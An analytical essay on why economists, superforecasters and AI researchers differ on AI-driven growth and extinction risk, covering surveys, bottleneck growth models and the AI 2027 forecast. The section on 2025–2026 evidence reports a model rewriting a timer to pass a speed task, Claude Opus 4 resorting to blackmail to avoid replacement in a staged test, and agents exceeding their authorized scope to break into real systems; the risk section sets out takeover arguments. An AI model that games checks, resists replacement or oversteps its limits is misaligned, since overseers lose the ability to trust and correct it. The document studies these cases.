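Nobody seems to have measured economists' views on extinction as directly as researchers have measured those of superforecasters and AI experts, so economists' views have to be inferred from their growth forecasts and from statements by individuals. Both suggest that most economists are closer to the superforecasters than to the AI experts. Economists as a profession plausibly give low odds of extinction, but the inference is weak because those who write about growth usually assume that humanity will survive.

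The 2026 panel's forecasts suggest that superforecasters' low odds of extinction in 2022 did not come from a general belief that AI is harmless. The median superforecaster gave a 70% probability to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, while the median expert gave 62%. If superforecasters believed AI was harmless in general, they should have given lower odds than the experts for these smaller accidents too.

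### Disagreement inside each group

In the tournament, 88 superforecasters estimated the chance of extinction from AI by 2100. Excluding answers of exactly zero, the highest estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest. The 29 AI experts who answered the same question disagreed less by this measure. All but two gave estimates between about 0.1% and near certainty, spread fairly evenly on a scale where each step multiplies the probability by ten. That spread suggests that roughly a quarter of the AI experts thought extinction less likely than the typical superforecaster did.

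Comparing answers by ratios exaggerates the disagreement among superforecasters. One in a billion is a thousand times one in a trillion, but nobody would act differently on the two figures. A move from 5% to 50% is only a tenfold change, yet someone who makes it may want to overhaul public policy. In percentage points, the AI experts disagreed with each other much more than the superforecasters did.

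Surveys of researchers show the same wide disagreement. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compares 241 AI models' answers to the general question with those of the 1,321 researchers from 2023. The middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%. By comparison, the medians of superforecasters and AI experts in the tournament were less than three percentage points apart.

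A person's group therefore predicts whether their estimate is likely to be higher or lower than other people's, but it is a poor predictor of the estimate itself. This weakens the case for explaining the disagreement by disciplinary priors. If AI researchers had learned a shared assumption about extinction from their training, their answers should be much more alike than they are. Economists in the 1970s were far more united in rejecting the forecast of collapse.

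The explanation may work better for smaller communities. The tournament's 15 specialists in existential risk were its most united group, with answers that differed by a factor of about ten to a hundred. In February 2026, 59 people who were due to attend the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and existential risk, gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34% for extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. They share an outlook, which AI researchers as a whole do not, but many of them chose this work because they were already worried.

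### Who chooses to answer

Surveys of ordinary researchers also depend on who responds. One commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers with no interest in AI risk may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none that would greatly affect the results. But 85% of the people they contacted did not reply. If those people would have given a mean of 8% on the general question, half the respondents' mean of 16%, the mean for everyone contacted would be about 9%.

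The 2024 survey probably also reached too few researchers at the companies building the most advanced systems. AI Impacts thinks so because these companies now publish less at the conferences where it found the names of people to survey. Nobody knows whether this raises or lowers the figures. Researchers at these companies see new abilities before anyone else, but people who believe that AI will probably kill everyone may be reluctant to work there.

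Some skeptics refuse to give a probability. Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher, said only that extinction through AI was less likely than extinction through an asteroid. Other critics argue that no evidence could support any figure, so publishing one makes a guess look more authoritative than it is. Most of these critics also doubt the danger, and a survey that asks for a percentage is likely to miss them.

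## Why do economists expect AI's effects to stay within historical experience?

Economists rarely give odds of extinction, but they have often estimated how much AI will add to economic growth. According to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026), forecasts by economists and AI researchers for the next decade range from 0.1 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year. Most economists are near the bottom. Many of them expect AI to become very capable, so their low forecasts come mainly from beliefs about how an economy absorbs new technology.

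### How the tasks AI cannot do limit output

If AI read all of a hospital's scans instantly and for almost nothing, the hospital could treat more patients, but only until it ran out of nurses, beds or operating rooms. Each of these is a bottleneck, a task or input that is hard to replace and so limits total output however cheap everything else becomes.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to the whole economy in "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth" (2019). They combined many tasks into total output with the same type of equation that economists had used for capital and resources in 1974. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and two equally important halves, it becomes

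Y = 2/(1/x + 1/z)

where x is the output of the tasks that AI can perform and z is the output of the rest. When both are 100, total output Y is 100. If AI raises x tenfold, Y rises to about 182. Another tenfold increase brings it only to 198, and even an infinite x gives no more than 200. Perfecting half of all tasks therefore at most doubles output.

The example assumes that workers whom AI replaces do nothing else useful. If they all moved to the remaining tasks and did them equally well, z would double too, and output could reach 400. In general, if AI perfects a share s of the tasks, output can grow to at most 1/(1 − s) times its old level if the replaced workers stay idle, and to at most 1/(1 − s)² times if they all move to the remaining tasks.

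| Share of tasks that AI perfects | Highest output if displaced workers stay idle | Highest output if they all move to the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

This argument therefore depends on many tasks staying beyond AI, or on AI taking them over slowly. The ceiling limits the level of output but not how fast output reaches it. If AI perfected half of all tasks within ten years and every displaced worker found new work, growth would be about 15 percentage points a year faster for that decade and would then fall back.

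Falling prices reinforce the limit. After the tenfold increase in the example, the AI tasks' share of spending drops from 50% to about 9%, so improving them further has little effect. Similarly, American farms employed about 40% of workers in 1900 and employ less than 2% today, and farming is now such a small part of the economy that even a dramatic improvement in it would barely raise growth. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who explained why services such as nursing and live music keep getting more expensive relative to manufactured goods.

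Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) note in *Explosive growth from AI automation* that growth can stay limited in Aghion, Jones and Jones's model even when automation is nearly complete, but that growth can also accelerate if AI automates research.

There is also little evidence for the figure of 0.5. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use it in their model in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* and trace it to one economist's estimate for three broad groups of occupations. Other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. If the value is 1 or higher, output would have no ceiling even if only half of all tasks were perfected.

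Korinek and colleagues, whose paper the Anthropic Institute published, keep the elasticity at 0.5 in three scenarios for the United States. In the modest scenario, AI makes gross domestic product (GDP) 1.6% higher in 2030 than it would otherwise be. In the substantial scenario, the gain is 8.3%. In the extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work, GDP is 32% higher and growth reaches 15% a year. They give no probabilities. With the same equation and elasticity, they get results both inside and far outside historical experience by changing their assumptions about what AI can do, how widely firms use it and how easily workers change jobs.

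### Acemoglu's estimate and the slow spread of new technology

The best-known low estimate is Daron Acemoglu's, in "The Simple Macroeconomics of AI" (2024). He used a standard rule of growth accounting:

gain in productivity = share of tasks that AI takes over × average cost saving on those tasks

Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from given amounts of labor and capital. Acemoglu started from a study that found AI could help with about 20% of tasks, weighted by their value. He assumed firms could profitably use it for 23% of these within ten years, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks. Early experiments suggested AI saved about 27% of labor costs, or 14% of total costs. Multiplying 4.6% by 14% gives a gain of roughly 0.66% over the decade, or less than 0.07% a year. He then lowered this estimate to 0.53% because the experiments had covered fairly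 easy tasks.

This calculation is easy to check, and an optimist would dispute its inputs. If AI took over 40% of tasks and cut their cost by 30%, the same rule would give a gain of 12% over the decade, or about 1.1% a year. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel estimated 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points a year from a study of what the AI model GPT-4 could do, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). Acemoglu's estimate also leaves out new products and scientific discoveries, which many enthusiasts consider AI's main benefit. It is a sensible estimate of what the AI of 2023 would do for existing work, but it gives little guidance about much more capable systems.

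Economists also expect firms to adopt AI slowly. When factory owners first bought electric motors, many replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old shafts and belts. Productivity rose quickly only in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations opened, when owners rebuilt their factories around small motors on each machine. AI may spread faster, because a firm can buy it over the internet, but so far its effects have been hard to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

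### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus, who had criticized the world models of the 1970s and 1990s, turned to AI in "Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?" (2021). He used "economic singularity" to mean a point after which growth keeps accelerating because computers replace other inputs. He worked out what patterns should appear in economic statistics if a singularity were approaching, rather than arguing about whether one was plausible.

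If computing can easily replace other inputs, businesses and consumers should spend a growing share of their money on it as it gets cheaper. Productivity growth should speed up, the amount of capital per unit of output should rise, and owners of capital should receive a growing share of national income. Nordhaus found that most of these predictions failed. Productivity growth, for instance, had slowed. Capital's share of income and the share of computers and software in the capital stock were both rising, but at their recent pace these trends would take roughly a century to reach the singularity. He concluded that it was not near.

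An economist who uses these tests has said in advance what would change their mind, which is rare in either dispute. But Nordhaus's data ended before current AI systems existed. The tests may also give late warning, because if AI replaces workers suddenly, the statistics will look normal until shortly before growth accelerates. Barnett and Morse's evidence of falling mineral costs had the same weakness.

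### What economists, AI experts and superforecasters forecast

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues ran the survey that most directly compares economists with other groups. Their final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 from policy institutes), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the experts received $100 an hour.

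Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI could do by 2030, whether or not firms had adopted it.

- With slow progress, AI is a useful assistant that can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day.
- With moderate progress, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- With rapid progress, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, finishes years of research in months or days, and controls robots that can help in any home or factory.

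AI counted as having an ability only if it was as cheap and reliable as a human. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance.

The table shows the median forecasts of yearly growth in American GDP. The last column gives the 80% range of a typical respondent in each group.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress | 80% range for 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
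|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

The economists did expect AI to matter. Their growth forecast of 2.5% for 2025–2029 is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues collected. But their forecast of 3.5% for a world where machines outdo people at most tasks is low, since American growth averaged 4.06% from 1951 to 1973 without such machines. Slower population growth explains part of the difference. Under rapid progress, the economists also expected only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by 2050, down from 62.6% in 2025, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, a share they last held in 1939.

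In their written reasons, economists most often mentioned slow and uneven adoption, and compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers. They also named shortages of power and chips, an aging population, trade wars and lower immigration. Even if AI progressed rapidly, they expected people to use generative AI in only 24% of working hours in 2030.

Forecasts varied much more within groups than between them. A quarter of the economists forecast growth of 4.5% or more for 2025–2029 under rapid progress, above the AI experts' median of 3.7%. No group forecast growth near 30%.

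Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey. The economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists. Reweighting the answers by experience and region made little difference, but it cannot correct for differences in opinion between those who completed the survey and those who didn't. For example, people at AI companies who expect the economy to be unrecognizable in five years may not want to spend eight hours forecasting labor statistics. Karger and colleagues also suspect that respondents relied too heavily on the historical data displayed next to each question. All the groups saw these data, which could make their views look more alike than they are.

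### Do they disagree about AI or about its effects?

In *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, Cunningham (2025) compared published forecasts and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". This implies that Acemoglu and the enthusiasts would forecast much the same growth if they agreed on what AI will be able to do. Karger and colleagues tested the claim by splitting up the variance of their respondents' forecasts, which measures how widely the forecasts are spread around their average.

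To see how this works, imagine choosing one of the scenarios at random, then an economist, and then a growth rate from the range that this economist considers possible in that scenario. Repeating this many times produces a wide spread of growth rates, for four reasons. For economists' forecasts of growth in 2030, the shares were:

| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth at a given level of AI capability | 78.7% |
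| Disagreement among economists about growth at a given level of AI capability | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about how capable AI will be | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists about how capable AI will be | 0.3% |

Most of the spread comes from each person's own uncertainty. Almost all the rest comes from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to the economy, which contradicts Cunningham's claim. The same pattern appears for employment, household income and inequality.

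The economists disagreed about how likely rapid AI progress is, despite the figure of 0.3%. A quarter gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts, because most of them think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. A 13-point difference in probability therefore changes the forecast by about 0.13 points. If they thought rapid progress would add 20 points, the same difference would change the forecast by almost three points. The result therefore applies to these economists and cannot explain how they differ from people who expect explosive growth, few of whom took part.

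The method also has technical limits. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement about which is likelier as disagreement about economic effects. This probably matters little, because the forecasts for the two scenarios are only about half a point apart. The "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, though, so two people who accept it may picture very different machines. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this, but think its effect was small because most respondents who departed from the description departed in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking than in robotics.

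In their view, the economists' reasons reflect "priors about economics and institutions" more than the particular AI scenario. This is the closest any study of the AI dispute comes to confirming that priors determine opinion. But superforecasters and AI experts gave forecasts similar to the economists', so economists do not seem to be the only ones with these priors.

### The case for explosive growth

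Some economists do expect much faster growth, or at least take the possibility seriously. Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reviewed the theory and found that if AI automates both production and research, growth could keep accelerating. In another study, Korinek modeled an economy with human-level AI in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse.

Erdil and Besiroglu, of the research group Epoch AI, explain why standard growth theory implies that growth could accelerate if AI can replace workers. An economy can normally use its output to make more machines but not more workers. With AI that replaces workers, investment could increase labor too. Doubling every input would roughly double output even with the same techniques, and part of the extra output would pay for research that improves those techniques, so output would more than double. Research has become harder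 over time, and in American data 1% more research effort eventually raises productivity by only about 0.32%. Growth would still accelerate if 1% more of all the other inputs raised output by more than 0.68%, a condition most economists would accept.

They also estimate growth without any technical progress. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the hardware for one AI worker would cost about $15,000. An economy that invested 20% of its output could then add workers fast enough to grow by more than 30% a year. Researchers have only very rough estimates of the brain's computing power, so the $15,000 could be far too low or too high.

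Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation and growth above 30% a year by 2100 at about even. They complain that many critics say land, energy or regulation will limit growth without calculating where the limit lies. The complaint is fair, because a bottleneck that stops growth at 20% a year would not support a forecast of 3%. But their own calculation treats an AI worker as a complete replacement for a person, which leaves out the tasks that cause bottlenecks. Their result is for an economy where AI can do every task, whereas Acemoglu's estimate is for one where AI has taken over less than 5% of them.

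Other writers seek a middle position. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* accepts that bottlenecks slow growth, but argues that AI could offset them if it takes over new tasks fast enough. It adds that even explosive growth might take decades to become noticeable. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* notes that the usual models assign each task to either a person or a machine. But AI can also ease a bottleneck without replacing the worker, for example by helping a nurse work faster.

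### Does AI research speed itself up?

Growth may accelerate first through AI's contribution to AI research. In September 2026, Cunningham and eight other economists examined whether this feedback could keep AI progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the supply of computer chips stopped growing. Two of the nine, Basil Halperin and Phil Trammell, had also worked on the survey.

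Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. This loop sustains an acceleration only if a 1% improvement in algorithms leads to a further improvement of more than 1%. Cunningham and colleagues measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many AI tests into one score. They estimate that a 1% improvement in algorithms raises the score by about 0.065 points, and that 1% more research effort eventually improves algorithms by about 1%. The loop therefore sustains an acceleration if each additional point on the index makes research at least 15% more productive, because 0.065 × 15% is about 1%.

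They estimate, from AI engineers' reports of their own productivity, that each point has added about 9% since AI coding agents appeared. At that rate, a 1% improvement leads to a further improvement of only about 0.6%, so progress would gradually slow without more people and chips. They call the calculation very rough and think the 9% has been rising. In a note for METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, two of them wrote that they could not rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

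Bottlenecks could also stop the loop. Researchers might run short of data or of chips for experiments, or AI might remain poor at choosing which ideas to pursue. Cunningham and colleagues also describe a narrow acceleration, in which AI becomes extremely good at work that is easy to check, such as programming, parts of mathematics and improving algorithms, but not at most of the work people pay for. AI research would then speed up while the wider economy grew much as before.

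### Why modest growth does not imply a low risk of extinction

Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among the things their model leaves out. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a summary of the 2026 survey, mentions that some economists named existential risk, war or social collapse as possible outcomes of rapid progress, but it gives no probabilities for them. Readers cannot infer these probabilities from median forecasts either. Two economists could both give 2.5% as their median forecast of growth even if one put the chance of extinction by 2050 at 3% and the other at one in a million.

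The surveyed economists forecast only 3.5% growth even when they assumed AI that surpasses people at most tasks. Because this modest forecast doesn't depend on AI staying weak, it doesn't suggest a low risk. The economists expected slow adoption, power shortages and an aging population to hold the economy back. Slow adoption might also reduce the danger, by giving people time to notice problems and by keeping AI out of important systems. The other limits offer less protection. A shortage of nurses keeps a hospital from treating more patients however good its AI is, but causing a catastrophe doesn't require every skill that an economy needs. A narrow acceleration could make AI dangerous before it had much effect on GDP.

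Charles Jones, who helped develop the bottleneck argument and write the 2026 scenarios, treated growth and extinction as separate quantities in "The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk" (2024). In his simplest example, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society can use AI for as long as it likes, then stop permanently. Jones valued a year of life at about six times a person's annual consumption. Using AI is worthwhile while its growth rate divided by the yearly risk is higher than this multiple. That ratio is 10, so society starts using AI. The multiple rises as people get richer, because they value their lives more relative to further consumption, and society stops using AI when the multiple reaches 10.

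How soon they stop depends on how much they enjoy extra wealth. If every doubling of income adds the same amount of satisfaction, they continue for 40 years. Over that time, consumption rises about 55-fold, with a 33% chance that everyone dies. Under another common assumption, that satisfaction levels off faster, they stop after four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. Jones also found that people would accept much larger risks if AI lengthened their lives as well as making them richer.

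Jones chose the 10% and the 1% as illustrations, and his model doesn't derive one from the other. His rule implies that slower growth makes any given risk harder to justify. If AI adds only one percentage point a year to consumption growth, using it is worthwhile only if the yearly risk of extinction is below about 0.17%.

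## Why do many AI researchers fear extinction, and why do superforecasters doubt it?

Surveys show how likely AI researchers think extinction is but reveal little about their reasons. Those who fear it usually argue in steps, from AI that outperforms people to an irreversible loss of control. Superforecasters accept the early steps about as readily as the worried researchers do, and their estimates are low mainly because they doubt the later steps.

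### The argument for a high risk

1. AI systems come to surpass people at most tasks. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, long thought this was at least thirty to fifty years away. He changed his mind in 2023, partly because copies of a digital system can learn from different data and then share everything they have learned, which brains cannot do.
2. Their goals are not reliably the ones that developers intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that engineers grow AI systems rather than design them. Training rewards good behavior, but developers cannot check which goals produce it. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplies energy, and people now buy sweeteners that supply none.
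3. Competition speeds up deployment. Yoshua Bengio points to the race between companies and between countries. A developer that spends an extra year on safety may fall behind one that does not, so each has a reason to release systems early and supervise them less.
4. People lose control. An AI agent can reach almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and nobody switches it off, so Hinton expects capable agents to seek control as a means to other ends. He knows of hardly any case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one, apart from babies and their mothers.
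5. The loss is permanent or lethal. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim that AI would hate people. They expect it to use the land, energy and materials that people need to live. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but in this case, they argue, nobody would survive the first one.

People who accept all five steps still disagree about how likely extinction is. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it almost certain if anyone builds superhuman AI with present methods, while Hinton has put the chance at 10% to 20% over thirty years.

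### What AI systems did in 2025 and 2026

The evidence is strongest for the first step. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. It was about four minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and at least sixteen hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above sixteen hours, and most of them involve software, so the results are weaker evidence about other work.

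Researchers have also shown that training can produce goals nobody chose. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on thousands of examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave hostile answers to about a fifth of a set of unrelated questions, for instance that AI should enslave people. The same year, METR found that an OpenAI model asked to make a program run faster had in one case rewritten the timer instead. These results show that developers cannot reliably predict what a system will pursue, but not that it will pursue one aim consistently for years, which a takeover would probably require.

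Much of the evidence for loss of control comes from staged tests. Anthropic placed sixteen models in a fictional company, where they could read emails showing that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96% of runs. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, so the figure is almost no guide to how often this would happen in ordinary use.

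Developers have since reported incidents outside simulations. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their agents had gone beyond their authorized scope during security tests and broken into the systems of real organizations. The Anthropic cases happened in misconfigured tests. METR investigated the OpenAI case and thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. The argument for high risk requires only that machines pursue a goal by means nobody approved, as these agents did, even if they were after a test score rather than plotting against humanity.

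Training can also reduce such behavior. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported in 2025 that training a model to reason about rules against secret actions cut those actions from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the model's outputs also mentioned possible testing more often, so some of the improvement may disappear outside tests.

### Which steps do superforecasters doubt?

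Some superforecasters doubted that AI would become so capable. McCluskey, quoted on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, recalled that many participants in the 2022 tournament suspected recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments. This doubt explains less of the disagreement than it might seem to. After the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labor or transform the economy as deeply, would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 then rose to only 1%, while the domain experts' rose to 6%.

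Many superforecasters start from the fact that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. That is sensible, but the record would show no human extinctions however dangerous the past was, because only survivors can examine it. It also covers only technologies that did not pursue goals. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues found in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* that skeptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while worried participants started from the many large mammals that died out after humans, a more intelligent species, arrived.

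The two sides chose different reference classes, and neither fits well. Humans build AI, test it and decide when to release it, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that extinction through AI resembles past events far less than even the collapse of the Soviet Union did. They conclude that no estimate of its probability should guide policy. If they are right, the superforecasters' 0.38% is no more trustworthy than the experts' 3%.

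Teams in the tournament also argued that killing everyone would be extremely hard. About two million people live in the Sahara, and isolated tribes depend on nobody else. An AI that wanted to protect itself would have little reason to hunt down villagers who could not threaten it. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the AI would not have to hunt anyone if its factories and power plants made the planet uninhabitable.

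However, this difficulty explains little of the gap between the groups. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.13%, and the AI experts' was 12%. The experts' median was nearly six times as high for this catastrophe, which need not kill everyone, and eight times as high for extinction.

The expectation that people will respond to warnings probably matters more. Tournament teams predicted that governments would regulate AI, that operators would keep it out of critical systems, and that armed forces would resist an attack. 80,000 Hours similarly reports that skeptics see the world as more resilient. Governments did respond to ozone depletion, though after a delay. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a sufficiently clever system would behave well until it was strong enough to win, so the decisive failure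 might come without warning. But weaker systems will probably fail first, as the agents did in 2026, and those failures give people a chance to act. Whether they act depends partly on the competition that Bengio worries about.

### What happens when forecasters multiply the steps?

In 2021 Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, divided the argument that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities. Carlsmith reported their answers in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (2023). An existential catastrophe can include a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive.

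| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build AI that plans, acts and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 90% |
| Systems that do not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that only look safe | 40% | 58% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
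| This leads to almost everyone permanently losing power | 40% | 5% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, multiplied | 5.1% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith about building AI and making it safe. Multiplying the probabilities of the first three premises gives 42% for the superforecasters and 21% for Carlsmith. For the last three, the products are 0.5% for the superforecasters and 25% for Carlsmith. They disagree most about what happens after developers have built dangerous systems, a question that requires knowledge of governments, armies and markets as well as computers. Expertise in AI helps less with that question than with whether the systems will work as intended.

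The last premise is partly a moral judgment. A superforecaster who says 40% may think people could live well under machines that hold all the power, and better evidence about AI might not change that opinion. Carlsmith gave this as one reason for not moving far towards the superforecasters' figure.

Small changes in the probabilities change their product a lot. If Carlsmith had raised each of his first five probabilities by a seventh, for instance from 40% to about 46%, his result would have nearly doubled, to about 10%. According to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10% a year later. Assigning 90% to all six premises gives 53%, while assigning 50% to all of them gives less than 2%.

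### Are the steps independent?

The superforecasters' own overall estimate was 1%, five times the product of their answers. Medians do not have to multiply neatly, because a different person may give the middle answer to each question. But there is also a more basic objection to the method, which is that the steps depend on one another. The correct rule is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A)

and people easily forget the words "given A".

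Suppose keeping advanced AI under control is equally likely to be easy or hard. Each of three later steps has a 10% chance if it is easy and a 90% chance if it is hard. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and a forecaster who multiplies the three averages gets 12.5%. The correct figure is about 36.5%, because all three steps happen 73% of the time in the hard case and 0.1% of the time in the easy one. Once the first step has happened, the hard case is much more likely, so the forecaster should raise the probabilities of the other two.

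Dependence between the premises can also lower the risk. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage, governments may shut down similar systems, which would make a complete loss of control less likely than it looked before. The superforecasters may have already allowed for such a response when they gave the loss-of-control premise 5%.

Soares has warned about a related mistake, which he and others call the multiple-stage fallacy. A forecaster who splits a claim into many parts and hesitates to give any of them a very high probability will always get a small product. The same method can also make survival look unlikely. If survival requires six things to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%. Carlsmith replied in a discussion of his *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* that leaving a claim whole can hide how many conditions it depends on. He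 added a version with fewer premises, stated both as conditions for disaster and as conditions for safety. This is a better safeguard than choosing one list of steps and trusting the product. Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters whether their direct estimates differed from their multiplied ones.

### AI researchers who disagree and economists who worry

Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. They have similar training and used similar methods for decades, yet LeCun rejects the argument that alarms the other two. He thinks language models cannot lead to human-level intelligence, and that better designs will gradually improve with safety built in, as jet engines did. He also denies that intelligence brings a desire to dominate.

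Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, answers this kind of skepticism in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), writing that deep learning has overcome one supposed limit after another for ten years. But he takes two of the remaining ones seriously: AI systems learn little after training ends, and they need far more data than people do. LeCun's reply about dominance is incomplete. Hinton's argument requires only that control is useful for reaching other goals, so an agent could seek control without any desire to dominate.

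Narayanan and Kapoor dispute what the argument assumes about deployment. In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) they compare AI to electricity and expect it to spread over decades, because organizations are slow to change and cautious where mistakes could do serious harm. They distinguish a system's abilities from the power that people give it. A company can limit what an agent has access to, monitor it and keep a way to stop it, whatever the agent's goals are. Agents got past such limits in the incidents of 2026. That is a reason not to be complacent about them, but it does not refute the proposal, because better limits might have held.

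The economist Charles Jones has weighed growth against the risk of extinction, and "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?" (2025) estimates how much to spend on reducing that risk. American officials consider it worth spending roughly $10 million to prevent one death. At that rate, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. Not all of the spending would be effective, but under most of Jones's assumptions the United States should spend at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who studied economics before working at OpenAI, and Philip Trammell have also modeled how growth affects existential risk.

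These examples do not show how common each view is in its field. LeCun is a stronger counterexample to the disciplinary explanation than Jones. Jones can take a small risk seriously without thinking it likely, whereas LeCun disagrees with Hinton and Bengio about whether the basic argument works.

### AI 2027 and its critics

The most widely read forecast of rapid AI progress is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It tells a month-by-month story in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent. In one of the story's two endings, the AI kills everyone. None of the writers thought 2027 was the median date, but they presented it as plausible and supported it with simulations.

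One of these simulations used METR's time horizons for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. It started at 15 minutes in 2025, with a first doubling after 4.5 months. In about 40% of its runs, the horizon grew exponentially, doubling at a constant rate. In another 40% or so, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, which the writers called superexponential growth. The time needed for n doublings is then

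4.5 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/(1 − 0.9) = 45 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) months

The answer never exceeds 45 months, however large n is, so the horizon becomes infinite before the end of 2029. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a computational physicist who writes as titotal, pointed out that this happens whatever horizon the curve starts from. The table gives the time needed to reach a horizon of ten working years (20,000 hours), before counting any help AI gives with the research.

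| Starting horizon | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 73 months | 37 months |
| One nanosecond | 252 months | 45 months |

With the superexponential curve, making the starting ability almost a trillion times smaller delays the result by only eight months. A reader who set it to 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation still got a most likely date in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The 10% figure therefore largely determined the answer, and the original simulation gave it no range of uncertainty. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, added one after the criticism.

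*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* (2025) objected that titotal demanded too close a match with past data. *The practical value of flawed models* (2025) praised the critique, and its writer had already put the chance of superexponential growth near zero because the curve looked suspicious. The project's best defense of the curve is the theoretical argument that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has, in effect, an infinite horizon, so the trend must bend upwards at some point if such AI ever arrives. This argument does not show that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should take 10% less time than the last.

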